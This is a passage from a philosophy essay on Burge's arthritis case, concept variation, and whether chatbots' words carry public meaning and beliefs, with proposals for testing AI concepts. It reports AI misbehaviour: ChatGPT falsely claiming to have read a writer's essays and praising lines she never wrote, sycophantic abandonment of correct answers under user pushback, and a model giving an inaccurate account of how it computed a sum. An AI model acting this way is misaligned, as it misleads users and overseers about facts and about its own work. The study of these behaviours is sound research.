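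These results challenge the water example more than the arthritis example. Burge follows Putnam in holding that the English word "water" does not apply to the liquid on the distant planet, but most people seem to think that in one sense it does. Burge stipulates what "arthritis" applies to in each community, so survey results cannot count against that part of his story. A public concept may have more than one standard, so a report such as "she believes that there is water in the pond" may be true on one standard and false on another. This supports Stich's view that the purpose of a report affects whether we should accept it.

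### How many concepts of a penguin there are

People who would defer to the same experts may still think about a thing very differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to estimate how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single target, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

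People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random. Marti and colleagues estimate that two people picked at random agree 50% of the time on average.

This second figure is puzzling because it ranged from 33% to 62% for individual words, and a simple rate of matching answers could not average as low as 33%. Each question had only two possible answers, so two people who tossed coins would agree half the time, and a random pair would agree more often than that if most people preferred one answer. The figure may be a stricter measure of agreement, in which case we should not compare it directly with the 88%.

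Better evidence that people differ comes from the way Marti and colleagues grouped them. About 90 people judged each target, and a statistical model grouped those who gave similar answers. A single group could put together people who answered very differently, while a separate group for each person would show nothing about what people have in common. The model balances keeping the number of groups small against keeping the answers within each group similar, and Marti and colleagues did not have to choose the number of groups beforehand.

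Before using a person's answers, the model assigns him a higher chance of joining a large group than a small one, and a small chance of starting a new group. For example, if it has already sorted nine people into groups of six and three, the tenth has a 6/10 chance of joining the first group, a 3/10 chance of joining the second, and a 1/10 chance of starting a third. His answers then change these chances, depending on how well they match each group's answers.

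The model also allows for carelessness. It assumes that two people in the same group will give the same answer 88% of the time, which is how often people repeated their own answer when asked again. So the model will tend to group two people together if their answers differ no more than one person's answers do from one try to the next.

This procedure found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal, and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many groups they had missed, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count species. If an ecologist catches many species only once, there are probably others she hasn't caught at all. The basic method squares the number of groups with one member, divides by twice the number of groups with two members, and adds the result to the number of groups found. If there are 12 groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate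 is 12 + 16/4, or 16. A refined version of this method gave between 5 and 50 groups in the whole population, depending on the word. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants.

A different task gave similar numbers. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each adjective applied, answering questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The model estimated 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Since the two tasks are so different, the groups are probably not just a product of the odd comparisons in the first one.

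The large number of groups in the first experiment matters because no single group included nearly everyone. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

People were also bad at guessing how many others agreed with them. They usually guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or nearly 80%, and guessed higher only when agreement was above that. If people make the same mistake in conversation, a speaker who reports someone's belief in her own words will tend to assume that the believer understands those words as she does. The friends of Burge's patient could talk to him about his arthritis for years and never suspect that he thought it could spread to his thigh.

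### Whether these are differences in concept

Marti and colleagues say that they measured concepts, but in Burge's sense of "concept" they seem mostly to have measured conceptions. They did not ask anyone to decide which animals were penguins. One person may find penguins more like whales because both swim, and another more like chickens because both are birds, yet the two people would pick out the same animals as penguins. The distinction is even clearer with politicians, since the people in the second experiment who disagreed about whether Donald Trump was interesting were all thinking about the same man.

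Marti and colleagues mention that several theories make the meaning of a word depend on such features. If one of these theories is right, most people do have different concepts of a finch, but by the same reasoning, the two doctors who disagree about a swollen ankle have different concepts of arthritis. Marti and colleagues also allow that some participants may have understood "interesting" differently, in which case they would seem to disagree about Trump when their disagreement was about the word.

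An older experiment by the linguist William Labov comes closer to measuring differences in extension. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) cite it in *Avoiding Conflict* as evidence that people apply even ordinary words such as "mug", "cup", "bowl" and "vase" differently when an object's width, depth, contents or handle changes. Two people may see the same wide cup, know everything about it, and still call it different things. By Segal's test, they would have different concepts. But they may also think the choice of word hardly matters, as Malt's participants did about the boat.

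Kabbach and Herbelot also doubt that we can learn how similar two people's concepts are from a limited set of answers. They tested this on computer models that represent word meanings by how often words occur together in a collection of texts, treating two models built from different texts as two speakers with different experiences. Adjusting the models to do better on lists of word similarities did not reliably make them more alike overall. They conclude that people communicate successfully by avoiding conflict, rather than by having concepts that match as closely as possible. Computer models are only indirect evidence about people, but Burge's patient fits this description well, since he could talk to his doctors easily as long as nobody mentioned his thigh.

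Petrenco and Günther (2026), in *Centroid analysis*, propose a quicker way of measuring how one person thinks about something. They collect the words that come to mind when the person reads a target word. A language model trained on a large collection of text gives each response a position in a space where words with similar uses lie close together, and the average of these positions is the estimate of the person's concept. They got the best results for individuals with at least eight responses per word. In an earlier experiment, Pugacheva and Günther asked people to convey a word without saying it, and pooled the responses of many participants. The original word was the closest to the average in 38.6% of cases and among the closest five in 73.4%.

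With this method, a researcher could ask the arthritis patient for associations before and after he saw his doctor. If "muscle" and "thigh" disappeared from his list, that would be good evidence that his conception had changed, but it would not show which concept he had at the start. Petrenco and Günther judge the method by how well it recovers the word that participants saw, so they assume that the responses express the concept that goes with that word. The positions in the space also come from the way many other people write. The method could show that the patient's associations were unusual, but not whether his thought about his thigh was a false thought about arthritis or a true one about tharthritis.

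### Judging what someone else's concept refers to

In other experiments, people judge what somebody else's concept refers to. Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, investigated two kinds of information that people might use to make this judgment. Descriptive information is what the other person associates with the word, and causal information is how the use of the word began and how it reached that person. Earlier work on proper names had suggested that some people rely on descriptions and others on causes.

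In two experiments, Genone and Lombrozo found that both kinds of information affected people's judgements. The results were similar for natural kinds and for nominal kinds, which depend on a definition and not on a common inner nature. A single person could rely on both kinds of information, so the variation was not just between two groups of people with different theories. They suggest that a hybrid theory, on which both factors help to determine what a concept refers to, may fit people's intuitions better than either traditional theory.

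A hybrid theory might explain why Burge finds the patient easier to judge than the man who calls a fruit drink "orangutans". Both men learned their words from people who used them correctly. But the patient is right about most of what he associates with arthritis, while the other man is wrong about almost everything he associates with orangutans. If people weigh both factors, they should, like Burge, readily say that the patient has beliefs about arthritis but hesitate about the other man.

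Genoveva Martí (2015), in *General Terms, Hybrid Theories and Ambiguity*, compares this work with another set of experiments, by Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon. Both teams reported variation in how people apply general terms, but they proposed different theories to explain it. A hybrid theory gives a term one meaning that depends on two factors, whereas an ambiguity theory gives it two meanings. The difference is important for belief reports because, if "arthritis" were ambiguous in this way, the report of the patient's belief could be true in one sense and false in the other, and two people who argued about it might both be right.

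*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports experiments in which participants contradicted each other and themselves, as they had in some earlier experiments. It attributes this to their not being competent with the terms, because such experiments use words that participants have never seen before or stories that are too fantastic. Tobia and colleagues would probably say that some of the apparent contradictions come from one word having two senses. Their results for modified salmon also suggest that a strange story is not the only cause of mixed answers. But the warning about new words is important for testing the tharthritis report, because people who have just learned the word "tharthritis" may have no reliable opinion about whether the patient believes that he has it in his thigh.

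According to *Experimental Philosophy of Language* (2015), some philosophers object to all such experiments on the grounds that facts about what speakers do are evidence for a psychological theory, but not for a theory of what words refer to. This objection has less force against experiments on belief reports, because Burge's first premise is a claim about what people do. He claims that people who know what arthritis is would use the word to report the patient's belief and would mean the report de dicto. An experimenter could test this by telling such people the story and asking them what the patient believes. Participants would also need a way to say that a report is natural but not literally true, as in the case of Marge and her "faucets".

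## Whether AI systems' words express public concepts

Burge's patient learned the word "arthritis" from casual conversation and reading, whereas a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns it from text alone. The model has no body, but it can produce the sentence "Arthritis cannot occur in the thigh." Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more useful as a chatbot.

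When a chatbot writes "arthritis", we can ask whether the word has its public meaning, whether the chatbot believes anything at all, and whether any belief it has contains the public concept of arthritis. These questions can have different answers even when the speaker is a person. The patient said something false in English, even if Crane is right that his belief was about tharthritis. Someone reading aloud from a phrase book in a language he does not know may produce a meaningful sentence without believing it.

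### The history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss only the words. In their example, ants at a picnic might by chance trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, or a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class, might send it in a text message. The ants would not have said anything, but Luke would have said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

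Suppose Luke first heard of Peano in a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. He could not tell the two men apart. His message is still about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a speaker can refer to something without being able to recognise it or describe it correctly, as long as his word has the right history.

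Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer a common argument that a model's words cannot refer to anything, because the model receives only strings of symbols and the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they stand for. They reply that these strings have histories too. People who were talking about arthritis wrote the sentences about arthritis in the training text. The model may have no access to this history, but Luke is also wrong about the history of his word.

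Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages on it. Most people would presumably say that Izzy had joined our speech community and could write about Peano. Izzy is human, so we naturally assume he has thoughts and intentions, and whether a model has them is part of the dispute. But the example suggests that someone can refer to things he has never seen or touched.

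Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses. They count its ability to hold an ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does, though they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. If membership also requires drawing suitable inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", models should be able to learn these, since connections between words are what they train on.

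A model may even belong to too many communities. Its training text probably includes both British and American writers, who use "chicory" for different plants, as in Stich's example. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make the reference of many of a model's words indeterminate, though they think people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Herman Cappelen, who with Deutsch denies that people need to defer semantically, has also applied externalism to AI. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argue that theories of meaning are modelled too closely on human beings. Mahant explains in a review of the book that they start from the premise that an AI system's outputs seem to have the same content as the corresponding human sentences, and ask how the outputs could have that content.

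One of their answers is that a system can refer to the "dominant causal source" of a body of information it received in training. So a model's word "Peano" would refer to Peano if most of the information it received with that name came from him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people are named Muhammad, and if most of what the model received with that name came from a famous boxer, the model's word would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

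The principle has a different difficulty with "arthritis". Every case of arthritis is also a case of tharthritis, so the inflamed joints that doctors examined before they wrote their textbooks were cases of both. We can't tell from those cases alone which one the model's word refers to. To explain why the word applies only to joints, we have to mention doctors' definition, and we then need a reason to think that this definition also governs the model's use of the word.

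### Borrowing a word without intending to

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know very little about. But they argue that a word has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended at least partly on what she intended.

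Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute a principle they call weak deference to Mandelkern and Linzen. Under this principle, someone uses a word with its conventional meaning if she acquired it by interacting with a community that has used it with that extension. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that weak deference leaves out the speaker's intention. They quote Kripke, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark does not have this intention.

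Weak deference seems too weak. A parrot in a doctor's waiting room might learn to say "arthritis" from the patients, but few people would conclude that it was talking about a disease. Mandelkern and Linzen also require the speaker to belong to the community, and they allow that this may take an implicit intention to use words as others do. A small child could have such an intention before she can say anything about meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it too.

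Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have implicit intentions in mind. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She understands the two names, remembers which train to take, and answers because of what she remembers. This connection between her belief and her answer is enough for an intention to communicate, even if she never thinks about the conventions of English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing like this happens in a model. The model splits text into pieces that are efficient to process but often aren't meaningful units, and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that a model can register that its numbers stand for words. If it has any beliefs, they say, these are about which pieces of text tend to occur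 together.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that early systems gave each word one fixed representation, whereas current models compute a new one each time the word occurs, from the words around it. In training, the representations of "racket" in passages about tennis move away from those in passages about awful noises. So a model may start with one number for "bat" and still distinguish the animal from the equipment before it produces its next word. This weakens the point about "bat", but it does not show that the model intends to talk about either the animal or the equipment.

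Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a thought experiment that resembles Burge's, in which the people who produced the training text spoke a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and the text had exactly the same statistical patterns. A model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs. They use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a model to a photocopier. A copy of a book is meaningful because the copier preserves the text, and Lederman and Mahowald think models are similarly sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns.

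This may be a good reply to Lederman and Mahowald, but it does not show that a model's words are meaningless. Burge's patient is also the same in both communities, yet Burge credits him with a different belief in each. If we conclude that the model's words have no meaning, we need to explain what the patient has that the model lacks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that he has an implicit intention to use the word as other people do.

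Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why chatbots' answers seem meaningful. In their view, we interpret an answer by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, we take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can learn true things by relying on it.

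### Whether human speakers need the intention

Stone and Stojnić think that even people can use words with their ordinary meanings without intending to. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She did not intend to use the word "rats", but her sentence is about rats, and it would lose her a point in a quiz. A doctor might text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse when he meant to send it to his child. If the nurse tests a patient at 4pm, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

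According to Stone and Stojnić, whether a word has its ordinary meaning depends on how the speaker produces it. Psychologists think that people store words in a kind of mental dictionary and select from it automatically when they talk. The speaker said "rats" because she selected the entry for that word, which she had acquired through a chain of speakers going back to whoever coined it. Stone and Stojnić argue that a model also acquires words from text with the right history and selects among them when it writes, so its words have their ordinary meanings regardless of what it intends, if anything. They say that the aardvark's owner has coined a new name that merely sounds like the old one.

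This account can also explain Sita's remark about the bat. She said something false about an animal because she selected the word for the animal, and we do not need to mention her intention separately. The parrot in the waiting room presumably has no such dictionary, so Stone and Stojnić can deny that it says anything about arthritis. Their account therefore does better than weak deference.

But the examples of mistakes show only that a speaker need not intend to use the particular word she says. The woman who said "rats" was still trying to speak English, and the doctor was trying to remind somebody about a test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that a general intention to speak English gives a word its usual meaning when a more specific intention goes wrong. A better test would be a case where someone mumbles "the arthritis has spread" in her sleep. If her words have their usual meaning,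 even the general intention is unnecessary, but I suspect people would disagree about whether they do.

Stone and Stojnić also compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs we count as chess moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules. This comparison isn't decisive either, because programmers built the program to play chess, and their intentions may be what makes its outputs count as moves. Stone and Stojnić themselves point out that nobody designs the particular sentences a chatbot produces.

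Their other argument is that we can criticise chatbots' sentences only if we treat them as meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word" of them and praised lines she had never written. We can call these claims false only if the sentences mean what they usually mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the sentences are false on the ersatz meaning that readers give them. This may be enough for everyday criticism, but they would still have to say, awkwardly, that a chatbot's wrong answer about arthritis is not strictly false.

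When a chatbot writes "arthritis", it seems more natural to say that the word has its public meaning than that it means nothing. Nobody in this dispute suggests that it means tharthritis. The argument that it means nothing assumes that a word has meaning only if its user has a certain intention, but human speakers may not need that intention.

### Whether the system believes anything

Even if a chatbot's sentence "Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints" has its public meaning, the chatbot may not believe it. Stone and Stojnić say that meaning is "a low bar" and does not require a mind. They contrast their view with more recent work by Cappelen and Dever, who hold that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that can know, believe and want things.

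Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments that language models have no mental states. One is that a model's successes do not carry over to similar tasks. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, she probably does not understand arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but think that isolated failures prove little. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", probably because they receive the word in a few chunks rather than letter by letter. People make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

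The other way to argue against attributing beliefs to a model is to explain its behaviour by its training or mechanism. If a model is only multiplying numbers to predict the next word, we seem to have no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that both explanations may be correct, just as we can explain what a person does by her nerve cells and also by her beliefs. Predicting the next word can also be a reasoning task, as when the text is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". They think this kind of argument works better against consciousness, because models train on many descriptions of people's experiences, which is plausibly enough to explain why models produce such descriptions.

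Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that our everyday habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models is some reason to think models have them, though further evidence could outweigh it. They recommend more caution about attributing conscious experience. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. On one theory, believers have to feel some discomfort when evidence goes against their beliefs, while on a more permissive theory even a chess computer might have beliefs. Stich found that our ordinary idea of belief did not settle whether a dog has beliefs, and the same may be true of chatbots.

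### Which concept a belief would contain

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, any beliefs a chatbot has would be about text. It might believe that the word "joints" often comes soon after the word "arthritis", but it would have no beliefs about joints. Burge refused to interpret his patient this way, partly because the patient was worried about his thigh, not a word. We can't assume that a chatbot has any such worry.

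Patrick Butlin, whose view Mandelkern and Linzen mention, thinks that whether an AI system's words express public concepts depends on what the system is for. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to continue texts, so it needed to represent words and how they occur together, but not skin or rashes. It could answer many trivia questions, but Butlin thinks this was because true sentences are often common. A medical chatbot, by contrast, has to work out what is wrong with its user. The best way to do this would probably be to build up a representation of the user's symptoms, and its accuracy would depend on the user's body.

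Butlin argues that such a chatbot could share our concepts for much the same reasons Burge gives for the patient. If it calls a felt-pen mark a "tattoo" and changes how it uses the word after a user corrects it, it is deferring to people who know better. It could not feel a headache, but Butlin thinks it could still have the concept of one. Its understanding would be incomplete in the opposite way from the patient's, since it might know everything in the textbooks and lack only the experience.

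Developers often turn language models into chatbots by further training, so the two are now harder to separate. On Butlin's account, we would have to ask what this training is for. If developers train a model to identify what is wrong with people's joints, there is a stronger case that it represents joints than if they train it only to produce answers that people like. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. A chatbot that gives in to anyone is not following expert usage, so it would not meet Butlin's condition for deferring to experts.

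Even if a chatbot met this condition, someone who agrees with Crane or Segal about the patient would want to know how the chatbot itself applies the word. Suppose it gives the dictionary definition of "arthritis" whenever asked, but puts patients with inflamed thigh muscles in the same category as arthritis patients when it sorts medical records. Its definition would still be a true sentence of English. If it has beliefs about those patients, Burge could say that it has the public concept and is making a mistake, while Crane could say that it has the concept of tharthritis and is right. To decide between them, we would need to know more about how it behaves and what happens inside it.

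## How to test which concept an AI system has

Researchers can test a chatbot in ways that no doctor could test Burge's patient. They can give it thousands of cases, restart the same conversation and correct the chatbot differently each time, and record what happens inside it while it answers. We can use this evidence to find out whether the chatbot's own concept matches the word we use to report its belief, whatever we conclude about the public meaning of its sentences.

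### Defining a word and using it

Teachers often ask for a definition to find out whether a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this usually works with people. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant example or statement into valid and invalid. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables has a mistaken interpretation, and all his haiku will be wrong in the same way. People misunderstand a concept in fairly few ways, so an examiner can rule out all of them with a few good questions.

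Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. A set is a keystone if any interpretation a human might have that agrees with the correct one on those questions agrees with it everywhere, and if no smaller part of the set has this property. But a model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no human would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

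In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The table shows how they did on other tasks with the concepts they had defined correctly.

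| Task | What the model had to do | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row has two figures because a model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that doubling inflates the numbers, and it halves all three rates. But Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the classification rate, and their standard errors are consistent with this, so the models did get about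 40% of the answers wrong on the other two tasks.

The post makes a better point when it objects that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who define these concepts correctly fail the same tasks. Students, for example, memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make some of the models' mistakes. This is plausible for "out" and "soft", but less obvious for the examples of psychological biases, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a more demanding keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. The models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

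The pattern of a model's mistakes is better evidence of which concept it has than the number of mistakes. Someone with the concept of tharthritis would misapply the word "arthritis" in a predictable way. A model that called the same thigh arthritic one day and healthy the next would not have a settled concept of either arthritis or tharthritis.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this by asking a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it separately whether what it had produced was an example. Their score is again twice the rate of disagreement, so GPT-4o's score of 0.64 means that it disagreed with itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem step by step before answering, scored 0.03, a disagreement rate of less than 2%. If o3-mini consistently misapplied a word, we would have a better reason to look for a concept of its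 own than we would with GPT-4o.

But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test of the same kind. When a model answered an exam question correctly, the researchers had it write related questions, answer them, and then grade its own answers. The grades conflicted with the expected ones about 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. Whenever a model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake in either the answer or the grade. The mistake may not be about the concept, since a model might lose track of a complicated question. Developers have replaced these models since early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but anyone could run the same tests on the newer models.

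Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think it is wrong to call GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme schemes an illusion, because the model could explain the scheme and recognise its own mistake. They argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel inside a model, and that different mechanisms may control explaining a rule and applying it. We cannot tell from a model's poem whether the model lacks a mechanism for applying a rule, has one that does not become active, or has one that other mechanisms override.

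The same separation can occur when a model answers correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it did this, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying. Both methods give 95, but the description doesn't match how the model got the answer.

A correct definition is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. We also need to check whether the model applies the word as competent speakers do, especially in cases where the public concept and its likely rivals differ. For example, a few questions about inflamed thighs might help us tell whether the model has the concept of arthritis or tharthritis, while even a hundred about inflamed knees would not, because both concepts apply to knees.

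### Giving way to corrections

The patient's reply to his doctor was some evidence of which concept he had. A chatbot's reply may be weaker evidence, because chatbots often give up a correct answer when a user objects, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often four small open models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions after a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model changed to wrong ones, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it changed to right ones. Qwen3-1.7B, which could write only a short reply before giving its final answer, had a cave rate of 3.9% and a correction rate of 3.3%. Qwen3-4B, which could write a long one, had rates of 13.6% and 43.2%.

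Suppose that half of a model's first answers are right, and leave aside changes from one wrong answer to another. If Qwen3-1.7B then changes an answer, the chance that the first answer was wrong is 3.3/(3.3 + 3.9), or 46%. We would have guessed 50% without seeing the change, so we have learned almost nothing. If Qwen3-4B changes an answer after a long reply, the chance is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%.

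Lee uses the same fraction to work out when challenging a model helps. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the cave rate and *c* the correction rate, a challenge changes the model's accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Accuracy rises only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). If the two rates are equal, a challenge helps only a model that gets fewer than half its first answers right.

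These calculations are about whether an answer was right, but equal rates cause the same problem when we want to know which concept a system has. Suppose we think a chatbot is equally likely to have the concept of arthritis or the concept of tharthritis. We tell it that arthritis occurs only in joints, and it agrees. If it agrees with 80% of all corrections, true or false, it would have agreed with a probability of 0.8 whichever concept it had. The probability that it has the public concept is therefore still (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the chatbot agreed with only 4% of all corrections.

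The wording of a reply may also be worthless as evidence. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but changed only 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. When Lee made it answer without writing anything first, it never changed its answer.

Lee's user gave no reason for objecting, whereas the patient's doctor told him something about the disease. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used much more capable models. They added a claim to exam questions and attributed it to different sources, such as the user, an expert or a textbook. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, and more often still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that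 changed their answer tended to choose the source's.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference, which suggests the models were not merely being polite. They may have treated the claim as evidence, much as the patient does if he defers to his doctor on a matter of fact. But the questions tested general knowledge, so the results do not show whether the models also deferred about what words mean.

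A model that resists false corrections may resist true ones too. In one comparison, the model had got half of the questions wrong, and on those the added claim gave the right answer. Overall, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a reliable source's claim 27% of the time. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the claims from reliable sources. When the researchers instructed models not to give in to users, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions earlier work that similarly found that models open to genuine evidence also risked dropping sound conclusions.

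Since these percentages combine true and false claims, we cannot tell from them how well either model distinguishes the two. SycEval, a 2025 test, has a similar problem. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate near 58%, but most of the changes were from wrong answers to right ones. *FIGS* (2026) objects to counting these changes as sycophancy, because a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge has done what it should.

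We can learn more about a chatbot's concept by pairing a true correction with a false one. In one conversation, we tell the chatbot that arthritis occurs only in joints. In another that starts from the same point, we tell it that arthritis also occurs in muscles. Nobody could do this with the patient, because he would remember the first correction when he heard the second.

Suppose a system with the public concept would accept the true correction with probability 0.9 and the false one with probability 0.2, while a system with the concept of tharthritis would accept them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and we assume the two reactions are independent. If the chatbot accepts the true correction and rejects the false one, the probability that it has the public concept rises from 0.5 to about 0.94, because 0.9 × 0.8 is much larger than 0.5 × 0.1. If it accepts both,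 the probability falls to about 0.29, but we should then suspect that it would agree with anything.

Even a chatbot that rejects the false correction may just be repeating the dictionary, which it has probably seen many times in training. So after each correction, we should also give it medical records that do not contain the word "arthritis" and ask it to pick out the arthritis cases. If it agrees that arthritis occurs only in joints but still picks out cases of inflamed thighs, the correction has changed what it writes about arthritis without changing how it sorts patients. If it leaves those cases out, it can follow the public rule, but it may have started doing so only when we corrected it. To find out how it understood the word before, we have to compare these results with how it sorted records in a conversation without any correction.

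### Reading a system's attitudes from its internals

Researchers might be able to find out what a model represents by studying its internal mechanisms, without relying on its outputs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they should try to identify the model's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or thinking there is a 50% chance that it is hot. Belief reports use that-clauses to describe the same kind of state.

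Chalmers thinks we need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts of killing and humans are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know that it represents a war as having started, we need to know whether it believes this or is trying to bring it about. His long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. The log of a chess program might include its goal of winning, its judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and its resulting goal of making that move.

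Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires. Chalmers therefore proposes generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, although it does not believe anything in the ordinary sense. He also includes states whose content is not like a sentence, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings.

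This lets researchers avoid one dispute, but they still have to choose how to word the that-clause. If someone puts the thermostat next to a radiator, they could say it represents wrongly that the room is at 70 degrees, or correctly that the air around its sensor is at 70 degrees. We have the same kind of choice when we report what Burge's patient believes.

Chalmers traces his project to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes. Lewis wanted to state Karl's beliefs both in our language and in Karl's own. Chalmers adds that a system may have some attitudes that can't be expressed in our language or its own, so we might need new notation for them.

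Philosophers and researchers mostly use two principles to decide what an internal state represents. According to the information principle, a state represents what it reliably occurs with, as when a nerve cell fires when an edge is present. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on or talk about. Suppose a state inside a medical chatbot occurs whenever a patient has an inflamed joint and leads the chatbot to recommend treatment for arthritis. Under both principles, the state could represent either arthritis or tharthritis, unless we find out what happens when the inflammation is outside the joints.

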